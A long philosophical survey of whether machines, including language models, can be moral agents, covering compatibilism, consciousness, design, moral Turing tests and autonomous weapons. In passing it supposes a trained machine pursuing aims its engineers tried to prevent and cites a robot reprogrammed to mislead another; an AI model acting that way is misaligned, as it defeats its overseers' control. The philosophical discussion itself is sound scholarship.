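Compatibilists, who hold that free will fits with determinism, reject Johnson's premise. They think an act is free if it comes from the agent's own reasons in the right way, even if earlier events settled what those reasons would be. A compatibilist would ask whether Jack was more afraid of prison than John, or hated violence more. If so, the two men did not have the same beliefs and desires. But if they were exactly alike until the moment John reached for the gun, nothing about John explains why he fired and Jack did not. The shooting then looks more like bad luck than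 like something John chose. Johnson could say that John himself is the explanation, but that leaves the difference between the two men's actions unexplained.

If the compatibilists are right, a computer's program can determine what it does without ruling out free will. That does not make the computer free, however. A vending machine's behavior is also determined, and no compatibilist thinks it has free will. To be free, the computer would have to act on reasons, and the reasons would have to be its own.

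### Landmines and worms

Johnson thinks the debate has wrongly forced people to choose between calling computers moral agents and leaving them out of morality altogether. She instead calls them moral entities, meaning that what they are and how they work make a moral difference, although they cannot act alone.

To explain this, she uses "intentionality" in a special sense for things that people make. An artefact has intentionality because its designer set it up to respond to certain inputs with certain outputs. A search engine, for example, turns typed words into a list of results, though no programmer specified every list. A stick also responds in regular ways to what we do with it, but nobody designed it to. She argues that whenever a computer does something, a "triad" of intentionality is at work: the designer's, the user's and the computer's own.

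Johnson's simplest case is a landmine that soldiers bury during a battle. Many years later a child steps on it and is killed. No one else was near the mine, no one meant to kill that child, and once she stepped on it, it had to explode. But someone designed the mine to explode under any sufficient weight, and the soldiers chose where to put it. Johnson therefore thinks it is a mistake to say that the mine acted by itself, or to treat the death like one caused by a falling rock.

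She then considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and infects them with a worm. It learns from each attempt which methods work best, so in time neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it gets in. Johnson thinks this makes no difference, because the program learns the way someone programmed it to learn. The designer and user have simply taken the risk of releasing something they do not fully understand.

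The triad explains well why a landmine is not like a rock, but it does not show that a machine cannot be an agent. When an army trains a soldier and an officer posts her to a checkpoint, their intentions help explain why she fires at a car, but she is still an agent. On Johnson's view, the soldier differs from the worm because she forms her own intentions. So the triad depends on the first of the five conditions, and anyone who thinks a computer could meet that condition can also accept the triad.

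### Intentional states in computers

Powers, who had worked on the five conditions with Johnson, came to think that computers could in principle meet all of them. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) groups Powers (2013) with Christian List as defenders of a functionalist view. On this view, a state counts as a belief or an intention because of what it does in the system, not what the system is made of.

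Powers imagines a computer that causes the death of a man called Jones. One of its internal states represents where Jones is standing, another represents that Jones is to be killed, and a third is the command to use lethal force. Powers thinks we would be tempted to regard the computer as a moral agent if these states caused the death while the program was running normally, but not if a power surge had flipped the relevant switches.

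An obvious objection is that these states mean something only to the programmers, as a map is about a city only because people read it that way. Powers calls this kind of meaning external and agrees that a moral agent needs the internal kind, in which the states are meaningful to the agent itself. But Powers can think of no evidence that would show a computer's states to be meaningless to it. Searching the circuits for a belief and failing to find one would not show this. If doctors scanned the brain of a man who had been behaving strangely, they might learn a lot about his brain without learning his reasons, because we explain reasons in terms of beliefs and plans, not neurons. To explain how programmed states could become the computer's own, Powers compares the computer to a child, who gets her genes and upbringing from other people and still grows up to have reasons of her own.

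These arguments make it hard to prove that a computer lacks internal meaning, but they give little reason to think that any computer has it. It would be just as hard to prove that a thermostat's states mean nothing to the thermostat. Powers also argues that intentional states do not require consciousness, because a book has contents without being conscious. But a book's contents are external, like a map's, so the example does not show that internal meaning can exist without consciousness.

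Gudmunsen avoids the problem by denying that there are two kinds of intentional state. In Gudmunsen's view, a state is intentional if it plays the right role, and we can recognise such states in machines the way we recognise them in groups. People say that a company wants to enter a market or believes that a rival is about to fail, and many theorists of collective agency take such statements literally, because the company is organised so that these states guide what it does. If this is enough for a company to have intentional states, many computers already have them too. Moral agency then requires intentionality, but the requirement is not hard to meet. Someone who agrees with Johnson will answer that this stretches mental words in the way she rejected. The two sides disagree about whether there is more to a belief than the role it plays, which philosophers were debating long before the question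 was applied to moral machines.

### Consciousness as a condition

A computer may feel nothing even if it can have beliefs and intentions, and some philosophers think that this alone would stop it from being a moral agent. In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma takes the ordinary idea of a moral agent to be that of an agent accountable for its behaviour. A dog is an agent because it does things, but a tree is not, because it only grows leaves. To be accountable as well, an agent needs two capacities.

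The agent must be able to choose its acts freely, which means at least that nothing else directly causes them. If someone injects a man with a drug that fills him with uncontrollable rage, the man does not freely choose what he does next. The agent must also know right from wrong. Himma says this requires having concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic moral principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying the principle correctly in clear cases. For example, the agent must see that a rule against murder forbids setting fire to someone.

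Himma thinks it is reasonable to suppose that every item in this list requires consciousness, though none mentions it. His main reason is that it would be irrational to praise or censure something that could not feel pride or shame. If he is right, we cannot know whether artificial moral agents are possible until we know whether machines can be conscious.

The argument is more convincing about accountability than about the capacity for moral reasoning. It is not obvious why a machine would need to feel anything to notice that a gun is loaded and that a rule about killing applies. Someone could therefore agree with Himma that an unconscious machine is not answerable for what it does and still think it could reason about ethics.

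Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, denies that algorithms are moral agents. She borrows the philosopher's zombie, an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves in the same way but has no experiences. A moral zombie could give money to charity or betray a friend, but it would never feel sympathy or guilt. She thinks algorithms are already something like moral zombies, because they take over human decisions about who gets a job or a prison sentence but experience nothing. Both can do good and harm, but so can a hurricane, which is not a moral agent. She asks whether it makes sense to call a moral zombie one.

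Véliz argues that a moral agent needs sentience, meaning at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. When we consider an act that might injure someone, we remember what pain is like and may flinch. Like David Hume, she thinks that beliefs alone never move us to act morally and that feelings must do so. In something that feels nothing, a "value" is only an item on a list with a number beside it. She concludes that Moor's third and fourth levels are one, since nothing could work out ethical problems for itself, as an explicit ethical agent does, without the consciousness of a full ethical agent.

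Véliz also considers whether algorithms are autonomous. She rejects, as tests of moral agency, most of the eight meanings of the word that the philosopher Nomy Arpaly distinguished. For example, moral agency can't be a matter of acting without other people's help, because a tornado does that, or of being true to oneself, because someone who always imitates other people is still a moral agent. She keeps only self-government and the ability to respond to reasons, and thinks that algorithms have neither. One of her examples is software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by looking for people in poor areas who have clicked on adverts for payday loans. The software cannot ask itself whether it is wrong to prey on them, and it cannot leave the job for a more ethical one.

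But this example does not support her claim about sentience. A moral zombie behaves exactly as we do, so some moral zombies would resign from such a job with every outward sign of disgust. A lack of feeling therefore cannot be the only thing that stops the software from doing the same. Véliz replies that a zombie's goals would not be its own, because nothing motivates it. This reply again relies on Hume's view of motivation, and a philosopher who thinks that recognising a duty can be enough to make someone act on it has no reason to accept her conclusion.

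Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, points out that consciousness is not enough for responsibility, since small children and people with dementia are conscious but not held responsible. He argues that it is not necessary either, because we blame a company that dumps sewage in a river and boycott its products, though we know it has no experiences. But a company has conscious people in it, which weakens the comparison with machines. The philosopher Stephanie Collins holds that a company can be responsible only because some of its members can be aware of doing wrong, and a machine has no members who could be aware of this for it.

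Semler (2025) challenges the condition more directly. According to the summary in MINT's *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*, she identifies four capacities at the core of moral agency: acting, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding morality. She then argues that something could have all four without being conscious. Himma also starts from a list of capacities, but he claims that his list implicitly requires consciousness. Semler and Véliz disagree most sharply about whether something can understand morality without being conscious, because Véliz thinks that nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without knowing what pain feels like.

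### Whether we could apply a test of consciousness

Gudmunsen turns Floridi and Sanders's point about access to other minds into a three-premise argument called the epistemic challenge. We do not know whether other agents are conscious. If we do not know this, our judgements about who is a moral agent cannot depend on it. If those judgements do not depend on it, consciousness cannot be a condition of moral agency.

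Gudmunsen thinks the argument as it stands fails at the start, because we do know that other people are conscious. They are built like us and behave like us, and it would be bizarre to suppose that you are the only one with experiences.

Himma, whom Gudmunsen quotes, objects that if we cannot tell which beings are conscious, it follows only that we cannot tell which are moral agents. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri make a similar objection to Floridi and Sanders. Leonard Dung illustrates the same point with water, which would still be H2O even if nobody could test for it.

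Gudmunsen answers with a variation on a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. On an imaginary planet, half the watery stuff is H2O and half is a different chemical, XYZ, and no one could ever tell them apart. The inhabitants call all of it "water". It is more natural to say that their word covers both chemicals than that they are wrong half the time. In the same way, if we could never tell which agents were conscious, our term "moral agent" could not single out the conscious ones.

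We can tell that other people are conscious, so Gudmunsen narrows the argument to non-humans. Experts disagree about whether fish feel pain. Viewers readily accept that aliens in films, or Worf in *Star Trek*, are conscious, but this may be only because human actors play them. They would be less sure about an intelligent gas. A theory of moral agency should apply to non-humans as well as humans, so it should not include a condition that we can check only in humans. Gudmunsen argues that keeping the condition would favour our own species for no good reason.

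Some philosophers of mind think that knowing more would not resolve the difficulty. Peter Carruthers and David Papineau argue that our word "conscious" applies equally well to a way of processing information and to the kind of brain tissue that does this processing in humans. Humans have both, but an octopus or a machine might have only the first, and our use of the word doesn't settle whether that would be enough to make it conscious. Gudmunsen offers this argument as extra support rather than as an essential step, because it relies on a disputed theory of consciousness.

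The narrower argument has a weakness that the broader one did not. Once we grant that we know other people are conscious, our idea of a moral agent may have been tied to conscious beings from the start, as the word "water" was tied to H2O long before anyone knew chemistry. A condition can also be hard to check in some creatures without being unfair to them. It is hard to tell whether a fish feels pain, but we do not conclude that pain is irrelevant to cruelty to fish. The epistemic challenge shows that a consciousness condition would be of little practical use to someone deciding about a particular machine, but not that the condition is false.

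### The objection from design

Gudmunsen argues that machines can have intentions and need not be conscious, but does not think any existing machine is a moral agent. In Gudmunsen's view, a moral agent must respond to moral reasons and also be autonomous, and ordinary artificial systems cannot do both. If engineers build a machine to give the right answers about ethics, it relies on their judgement, like a person who does whatever a wiser friend advises.

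Hew (2014), in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, develops this objection from the example of a mousetrap. A mousetrap follows a rule by snapping shut when the pressure on its trigger passes a certain level, but it deserves no praise for catching the mouse, because people supplied the rule. Hew then takes any system and asks which systems supplied its rules, which supplied the rules of those systems, and so on. If every chain leads in a finite number of steps to a human being outside the chain, the original system is not a moral agent and those human beings are responsible for it.

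An email filter can learn which messages its user wants. A learning program writes the filter's sorting rules, but a programmer wrote the learning program. Hew argues that the filter is not a moral agent because its rules ultimately come from a person, and that the same is true of self-modifying code and of programs that evolve by competing with one another. In each case some part of the system changes, but the part that makes the changes stays as a programmer wrote it.

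A long chain of machines does not remove human responsibility. If responsibility faded each time one machine built another, people could escape responsibility for a mousetrap by having it built at the end of a chain of a thousand machines. Hew thought this absurd, since the mousetrap would be the same. A machine could pass the test only if the chain formed a loop, in which one system supplied rules to another that then rewrote the first, until nothing recognisable was left of what people had put in. Hew claimed only that no technology in sight in 2014 could do this, not that it was impossible.

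The test is hard to apply to people, because much of what a child believes about right and wrong comes from her parents, so her rules seem to trace back to other humans in one step. Hew avoids this by proposing that an adult in her right mind counts as one of the suppliers of her own rules. This is plausible, because adults do reflect on how they were brought up and sometimes reject it. But they reflect with brains they did not design, just as the filter learns with a program it did not write. If people can supply their own rules this way, we need a reason why a machine could not. Answering that people are free or conscious would fall back on the other objections.

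Courtenage compares machines with companies to try to explain what is wrong with having a designer. Most philosophers who write about groups think that a well-organised company can be morally responsible, because it has aims, can weigh its options and choose between them, and can define in its policies what counts as harm. An intelligent machine seems to have all these features, so if the company is responsible, it seems the machine should be too.

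Courtenage answers that the machine is like the victim of hidden manipulation. Suppose that X wants Z to suffer, and secretly makes sure that Y can do only things that hurt Z. Y may still be responsible, because Y might have wanted to hurt Z anyway. But suppose X tampers with Y's mind, so that Y cannot conceive of doing anything else. Y acts on Y's own desires and feels free, but X put those desires there, so we would not hold Y responsible. Robert Kane, a philosopher of free will, calls this covert nonconstraining control. According to Courtenage, designers do the same thing to a machine, because the purpose of a design is to make the machine want what its makers want.

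A company also has a design, set out in its founding documents and policies. But the objection does not apply to it, because it is partly made of people, whose wills the design does not control. If the directors come to care about pollution, they can change the company's aims. People also use and update machines, but are not part of them.

Courtenage argues that randomness does not free a machine from its design. Someone who rolls a die to decide whether to hurt another person is still responsible, because he chose to roll it and to obey the result, whereas the machine did not choose to use a random number generator. The ability to rewrite its own code does not free the machine either, because the standards by which it judges what needs rewriting come from its original design.

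The comparison with manipulation is inexact because Y had a mind of her own before X interfered with it, and that is a large part of what X did wrong. A machine has no earlier will for its designers to override. In this respect, designing a machine is more like bringing up a child than brainwashing an adult, and we do not excuse adults from responsibility because they had an upbringing. Successful manipulators also get what they want. If engineers trained a machine and it came to pursue something they never wanted and tried to prevent, it would be strange to say that their design controlled it.

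Courtenage makes a similar concession. If someone built a robot with only the general aim of making people happy by being happy itself, and left it to learn how from happy people, its design might be weak enough for the robot to be responsible for its choices. Courtenage does not say how weak the design would have to be. This matters because the objection has changed from a claim about all machines to a claim about how tightly people control them.

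Gudmunsen makes a similar exception for special kinds of design, but thinks the most promising way to create an artificial moral agent is to let it evolve. Artificial life researchers already create simulated organisms that compete and reproduce, and some of these might come to respond to moral reasons as our ancestors did. This would fail Hew's test, because a programmer decides how the organisms reproduce and which ones survive. The two disagree about whether setting up a process is the same as supplying its results. A gardener who plants a hedge supplies the hedge but not the position of each leaf, and it is not clear which of these a machine's values would more closely resemble.

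### Guide dogs and robots

John Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, sets three conditions for moral agency that a machine with a designer could meet. The robot must be significantly independent of its programmers and operators. Its behaviour must be impossible to explain without ascribing to it some intention to do good or harm. And it must behave in a way that shows it understands its responsibility to some other moral agent. The robot need not be a person, or have free will in a sense that philosophers have been unable to prove even in human beings.

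Sullins bases part of his case on a similarity he sees between guide dogs and the autonomous robots that engineers hope to build. If technology is the manipulation of nature for human purposes, then domestic dogs are a technology, since we have bred and trained them for our use. Yet when a guide dog helps a blind person safely across a road, we praise the dog as well as the trainer.

The essay *Probing Networked Agency* rejects the comparison between dogs and robots. A dog has a nature of its own before anyone trains it, and dogs of one breed tend to behave alike even when they grow up in very different homes. A trainer has to work with that nature and can never completely remove it. A robot has no such nature, because people made all of it. The essay answers the reply that natural selection "designed" the dog by arguing that, as far as anyone can show, no one intended the result. On this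 view, a machine is excused because its designer meant it to behave in a certain way.

But a nature that people did not create cannot be enough to make something responsible. People have shaped the nature of dogs more than that of wolves, yet nobody thinks a wolf is more to blame than a dog for killing a sheep. The essay also cites Johnson and Mario Verdicchio (2018), who say that people fully understand how a robot's circuits work and that human coders wrote all its instructions. This may be true of the circuits, but the people who build a learning machine may not know what it has learned. Johnson had already accepted this when she described the worm.

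We praise a guide dog like the one in Sullins's example partly because praise makes it more likely to repeat what it did, and partly because we are fond of it. Neither reason requires us to think the dog deserves moral credit. So even if robots are exactly like guide dogs, they may be agents only in a sense that most of the critics never denied.

### Sampling and choosing

Large language models revive all these objections because they can talk about their reasons and can give different answers to the same question, as a person might after changing her mind. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that they are still not fit to be held responsible for anything. In Keshet's view, an agent can be morally responsible only if it can commit itself to what it does. To do that, it must have thoughts that are meaningful to it and be able to regard its actions as its own, and Keshet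 argues that language models can do neither.

Keshet thinks that everything a language model writes is like the reading on a thermometer, which means something only to the people who look at it. A thermometer that reads 22°C in a freezing room is therefore broken rather than mistaken, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake. This difference between having meaningful thoughts and only seeming to have them is close to the one Powers drew.

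A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the program running the model picks one. Suppose someone asks whether to report a friend for stealing, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6, "No" 0.3 and "Perhaps" 0.1. If the program always takes the most probable token, every answer will begin with "Yes". If it samples from all the probabilities, about three answers in ten will begin with "No". If it samples only from the two most probable tokens, the chance of "No" rises to 0.3/0.9, or one in three.

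A system whose output varies randomly can look from outside like someone torn between two courses of action. Keshet replies that randomness makes a system less predictable but does not make it the author of what it produces. The same applies, in Keshet's view, to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They may produce several lines of argument and select the most common conclusion, but Keshet regards this as statistical selection, in which the model does not weigh the arguments as reasons or adopt one as its own. A model may produce a statement in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, and a justification for breaking them in another, without treating either as binding.

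Keshet is right that sampling is not choosing, but the point matters less than the title suggests. The random step is easy to remove by having the program always take the most probable token. The model would then be fully predictable, and Keshet would be no more willing to call it responsible. A compatibilist's judgment would not change either, since compatibilists do not think that freedom depends on chance. Keshet accepts compatibilism and says that language models also fail its test, because statistical correlations, not reasons, govern their behaviour.

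A functionalist will answer that this confuses two levels of description. We could describe a person deciding whether to report a friend by listing which of her neurons fire. That list would not mention reasons either, but she could still have them. Similarly, a model may weigh one consideration against another by calculating probabilities for tokens. To find out whether it does, we would have to study how the calculation works, and calling it statistical is not enough. The fact that a model begins by learning to predict text that people wrote does not settle the matter either. Developers often train it further by rewarding some of its answers over others, and in any case, how a system acquired an ability does not tell us what the ability is.

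Keshet replies to functionalism that a system can match a person's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. But this is an argument against behaviourism, which considers only inputs and outputs. As Gudmunsen explains, functionalists also care about the states in between. They can agree that a giant table of ready-made answers would not be committed to those answers, and still think that a system with the right internal organisation would be committed to its own.

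Functionalists still have to show that a machine can be committed to something. On their view, commitment is a matter of what a state does, so a system that has promised to keep a secret must have a state that lasts, makes it refuse later requests to reveal the secret, and leads it to treat a lapse as its own failure. A model that promises in one conversation and has no record of the promise in the next lacks such a state. Engineers could give it a memory, and it might then keep its word reliably. Keshet would presumably say that it was still only simulating commitment, and a functionalist would ask what was missing.

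## The objection that machines cannot understand or act for moral reasons

A critic could agree that a machine reliably keeps its promises and still deny that it understands why promises matter. The question is whether a machine can recognise what counts morally for or against an act, and act for that reason. This is hard to find out, because a machine that understood ethics and one that did not might give the same answers. Critics can raise this objection without deciding whether machines are conscious or have free will.

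### The moral Turing test

Allen, Varner and Zinser wanted a test for artificial moral agents that philosophers could use without first agreeing about ethics. In their moral Turing test, judges discuss morality with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judges cannot identify it more often than they would by chance. Guessing would be right about half the time, so 52 correct identifications in 100 conversations would be hard to distinguish from luck, but 70 would mean the machine had failed.

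Allen, Varner and Zinser had doubts about their own test because it rewards a machine for explaining its moral views well. A Kantian might accept this, but a utilitarian will care more about what the machine does. They therefore suggested showing judges paired descriptions of real actions, one by a person and one by a machine, with no clues to which was which. But judges might then recognise the machine because it behaved better than people do, and it would be perverse to fail it for that. In their "comparative" version, judges say which of the two is less moral, and the machine passes if they do not choose it significantly more often than the person.

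Even this version has problems. People often behave badly, so a machine that behaves no worse than they do may not be good enough. A machine could also behave well on average but occasionally do something terrible.

Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that the test measures conversation, while morality is mainly about what we do. This is a good objection to the original version, but it is less fair to the comparative one, in which a judge reads descriptions of actions. Even then, the judge depends on whoever chose and wrote the descriptions. Bohn defended the test in *The Moral Turing Test*, Diane Proudfoot responded in 2024, and Bohn replied the following year.

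### Data and meaning

Stahl predicted in *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004) that computers would not pass the moral Turing test any time soon. He defined information as data with meaning and argued that computers have only the data.

Stahl tried to make the test as easy as possible for the computer. He considered only ethical theories on which moral statements can be true or false, such as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, because these seem to suit a machine best. A computer can add up benefits faster than a person can, and it has no feelings that would lead it to favour some people over others. It can also check whether a principle would defeat itself if everyone followed it, which Kant thought was true of a principle permitting lies.

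But before the computer can apply either theory, it has to identify which facts matter. Stahl gives the example of someone pushing an old lady off the pavement into the road. We can't judge this until we know more. Perhaps a reckless skater was about to hit her, or she asked to be pushed, or a bird startled the person who pushed her, or that person wanted her dead and a lorry was coming. The situation contains endless other facts, most of them irrelevant, and Stahl says no algorithm can settle in advance which ones count. People can tell because they are involved in such situations and share a way of life with the others in them.

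Stahl adopts Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that a word's meaning lies in its use, so to understand moral language, a computer would have to take part in using and developing it. This seems circular, since nobody can take part in a moral discussion without already understanding some of it. Children get past this problem by growing up among people who talk to and correct them. Stahl thinks a computer would need something similar, including a body, emotions and the ability to learn.

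He limited his argument to the computers of his time and did not claim that this was impossible. He said that a machine that could pass the ordinary Turing test could probably pass the moral one too, but that passing would show little about how the machine behaved.

Language models have weakened the part of the argument about relevance. Given the story of the old lady, a current model can identify whether a lorry was coming as relevant and the colour of her coat as irrelevant. No programmer had to list the relevant facts, because the model learned the pattern from text. The part about meaning is harder to assess. People now discuss moral problems with language models every day, so in one sense the models already use moral language. But using language also involves acting on it. Someone who understands "She's in danger" will usually do something about it, and a model that only writes replies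 has few chances to show that it would.

### Judgement without rules

The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) looked for objections to autonomous weapons that better engineering could not remove. They developed two, which machine learning affects differently.

The anti-codifiability argument has two premises: a machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can reduce moral judgement to a complete list of rules, and people cannot do this. The conclusion is that no machine can exercise moral judgement. To support the second premise, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser cite John McDowell, who argued that however carefully we write a moral code, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. They also cite Dancy's view that moral judgement does not need principles. Many philosophers who believe in principles agree that applying them takes judgement.

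*Can we program or train robots to be good?* (Sharkey, 2017) uses the rules of engagement in Kosovo to illustrate the difficulty. The rules allowed soldiers to use minimum force, including opening fire, against someone about to endanger life unlawfully, if there was no other way to prevent it. To follow this rule, a soldier has to decide whether a man running towards a checkpoint means to attack it or is fleeing from someone else. An officer could write a further rule about running men, but the soldier would need judgement to apply that one too.

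The premise about machines is the weak one. A machine built from the bottom up can learn from examples of good decisions without anyone stating the principle behind them. Someone could in principle print out all the numbers in the resulting program, but the printout would not be a moral code in McDowell's sense, because nobody could read it and use it to work out what to do. The anti-codifiability argument therefore does not apply to learning systems, although testing may show that they judge badly.

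Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also accept that a machine with no moral judgement might do less harm than a person. They distinguish moral mistakes from empirical ones, such as taking a farmer for a soldier, and practical ones, such as firing too late. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions a soldier makes 60 empirical mistakes, 20 practical ones and 20 moral ones, while a machine makes 10 empirical, 5 practical and 40 moral. The machine makes twice as many moral mistakes but only 55 mistakes in total, compared with the soldier's 100. Unless moral mistakes are much worse than the others, there is a case for using the machine.

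### Acting for the right reasons

Their other argument is meant to apply even to a machine that makes no mistakes. In one example, a racist joins the army because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnic group. His country is fighting a just war against them, and he shoots only enemy soldiers he is allowed to shoot. In another, a sociopathic soldier obeys the laws of war but does not see other people's suffering as a reason for anything. Neither man breaks a rule, but we would think badly of an army that deliberately recruited such people. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser explain this by saying that people who kill in war should do so for the right reasons.

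Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think that a machine cannot act for the right reasons because it cannot act for reasons at all. To act for a reason, an agent must treat some fact as counting in favour of the act. On one theory, this means having something like a belief that the fact counts, and on another, it means that the fact stands out when the agent thinks about what to do. They deny that machines can have either attitude.

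This argument also applies to machines that learn. If engineers reward a machine for sparing civilians, it may learn to spare them, but the sociopath spares them too. Anyone who thinks the machine does so for the right reason has to say something about what goes on inside it.

The comparison with the sociopath is not quite fair, however. One reason we don't want him in the army is that we doubt he will behave well when nobody is watching, and we would not have this worry about a machine if we knew it would behave well everywhere. Nobody objects that an artillery shell kills without the right reasons either, because we look for the reasons in the people who fired it. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser answer that an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, chooses whom to kill. Their argument therefore requires a kind of choice that a machine can make without having reasons, but that still ought to be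 made for the right reasons. A critic may doubt that there is such a kind of choice.

The argument also has an awkward consequence, which Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept. A landmine that could recognise children and not explode under them would face an objection that an ordinary landmine does not, because only the mine that recognises children would choose its victims. They say that this objection can be outweighed, and the children saved seem more than enough to outweigh it.

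The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a military robot, to be useful, must draw the same distinctions between combatants and civilians that soldiers draw. Because it will sometimes get them wrong, engineers have reason to build robots that can interpret people's blame and change their behaviour in response. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could reply that this wouldn't show that the robots act for moral reasons, since a clever sociopath also learns from criticism.

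### Adam's father

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) argues that people who want to build ethics into machines have misunderstood ethics. His main example concerns Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live for another ten years with a poorer quality of life. If they stop, he will probably die and his organs could save three people. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who has often failed to live by his theory, and he has left no instructions. Adam can't decide, so he installs an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists. The app predicts very accurately what a panel of experts would advise, and Adam sleeps well after following its suggestion.

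Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate the interest on a mortgage, and Charles, who takes a noisy car to a garage and follows the mechanic's advice without further thought. Brian and Charles have behaved sensibly, and if the advice turns out to be wrong, they can tell themselves that they were not at fault. Adam's behaviour is a caricature of moral thinking, and if he later regrets the decision, he will not be able to tell himself that the app made it.

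Sparrow takes his explanation from the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, who taught him, and is unsure how much he has added beyond applying Gaita's ideas to AI. A sum has the same answer whoever does it, so anyone could work out Brian's interest for him. A moral problem also has better and worse answers, but it belongs to a particular person. Nobody else could decide for Adam, because Adam is the one who will have let his father die or kept him alive.

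Gaita also thinks that moral advice depends on who gives it. Someone who has faced a similar decision and lived with it can help Adam see what is at stake, while a glib person could use the same words and tell him nothing. Sparrow observes that a remark can be profound when a wise person makes it and banal when printed on a tea towel. We judge whether people mean what they say from their lives as well as their faces and voices. He concludes that a machine's advice is like advice from a book, and that the machine has no moral authority because it has no life that could show whether it understood what it was saying.

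Sparrow also argues that a machine cannot face a moral problem of its own because it cannot feel remorse. To believe that a machine felt remorse, we would need to be able to tell real remorse from an imitation. We can usually see that other people are sorry without having to infer it. But however much a machine wrote or said, we could still doubt that it meant it.

Adam's story supports only part of this argument. If he had phoned a wise aunt, done whatever she said and gone straight to bed, we would criticise him in the same way, even though the aunt understands ethics. The story shows that Adam should not hand over the decision to anyone else. To show that machines cannot understand ethics, Sparrow needs the claims about authority and remorse, which are much more open to dispute. He accepts that a machine might one day have a face and a place in our daily lives that would justify us in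 believing it was sorry, but he suspects that it would then be unclear whether it was still a machine. If so, the claim that machines cannot be moral risks becoming true by definition.

### Gogoshin's reply

Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, agrees that ethics is personal and changes the story so that this counts in favour of the machine. In the new version, nobody knows Zack better than Adam does, and nobody knows Adam better than Hal, a companion program that has observed him for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is desperate, short of time and about to toss a coin. He asks Hal what he should do in light of his own values and his father's, knowing that he will be responsible for the decision either way. Gogoshin thinks we would not criticise him for this.

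That seems right, but Hal's skill is in knowing Adam. If Adam were a selfish man who wanted his inheritance, Hal would predict his choices just as accurately. Gogoshin accepts that Hal may have no values of its own and that a good adviser should be able to point out considerations Adam has missed, but doubts that an adviser needs a life history to do this. Someone might read a message on a tea towel, think it over and decide to live by it, without knowing anything about who put it there.

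Gogoshin also points out that people usually know what they ought to do, and that when they fail to do it, they are being selfish, impulsive or inattentive. A machine might find it easier than people do to act on its own moral judgments. Remorse helps people behave well, but something else might serve that purpose in a machine. Sparrow could answer that this changes the subject, because he asks what it is to take a moral problem seriously, while Gogoshin describes how to get good behaviour. They disagree about whether a machine that noticed what mattered and always acted on it, but could never feel remorse, would be missing anything.

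### Caring about something

Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist, thinks that machines would lack care. Her paper *Can robots be responsible moral agents?* (2017) draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland's account of how morality began. Mammals try to stay alive and avoid pain. Hormones such as oxytocin extend this concern to their young and close relatives, so a mother becomes anxious when her baby is in danger. Social animals also suffer when others exclude them or disapprove of them. Sharkey thinks that our sense of justice grew out of these feelings, and she finds signs of it in other mammals. In one experiment, capuchin monkeys working for treats refused to continue when they saw another monkey get a better treat for the same work.

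A robot has nothing from which such concern could develop. It would feel no pain or anxiety if someone took off one of its wheels, so it is hard to see how it could care about an injury to anyone else. Engineers could program it to act as if it cared, but they could as easily program it to do the opposite. Sharkey's companion paper describes a game in which one robot warned a second robot, standing in for a person, that the second was heading for the wrong place. After a change to the program, the first robot sent the second the wrong way.

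Danaher (2019), in *Should we create artificial moral agents?*, calls the biology in this argument "a bit of a red herring". On his reading, Sharkey's real claim is that moral agency requires emotions such as sympathy, shame and resentment, and she assumes that only living things can have emotions. This reading makes the argument clearer, because someone could accept either claim without the other. It also separates the history of morality from what morality requires. Our concern for other people may have grown out of a fear of pain, but some people are born unable to feel physical pain and can still be kind. And if care were enough for moral agency, the monkeys would be moral agents, which few people believe. Sharkey admits that it is difficult to rule out a future robot raised to be moral. She is sceptical because robots lack a biological basis for morality and because nobody has yet built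 one with a good general grasp of right and wrong.

### Producing and acting

Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, rely on Aristotle's distinction between producing (*poiesis*) and acting (*praxis*). A carpenter works to produce a chair, which is separate from the work itself, and we can judge the chair without knowing how he made it. But to judge a woman's gift of money to a beggar, we need to know why she gave it, since she may have wanted to help him or to impress a photographer. If she gave out of kindness, the act also helps to make her a generous person, which Aristotle considered part of living well.

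Sison and Redín argue that machines can produce results but cannot act. A machine's purpose is always a result outside itself, such as a clean floor or a won game of chess, and someone else chose that purpose. The machine can look for the best means but cannot judge whether the purpose is worth pursuing. They say that acting requires an agent to start from its own desires, know what it is doing and aim at a good life as a whole. A machine has no life to make good or bad, so they compare calling it ethical to calling a teddy bear good.

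Sison and Redín explain why good results alone do not make a machine ethical. But we cannot use their distinction between production and action to determine which things can act. A carpenter making a chair is both producing and acting, and he may be acting dishonestly if he hides rotten wood with paint. To show that a machine only produces, Sison and Redín have to show that it has no aims of its own. They argue this partly by appealing to Aristotle's belief that living things have souls, which they admit nobody can verify. Someone who does not share this belief will want another reason to think that a machine's aims can never become its own.

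### Norms and optimisation

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) argues that language models cannot respond to norms at all because of how developers train them. This argument does not depend on souls or feelings.

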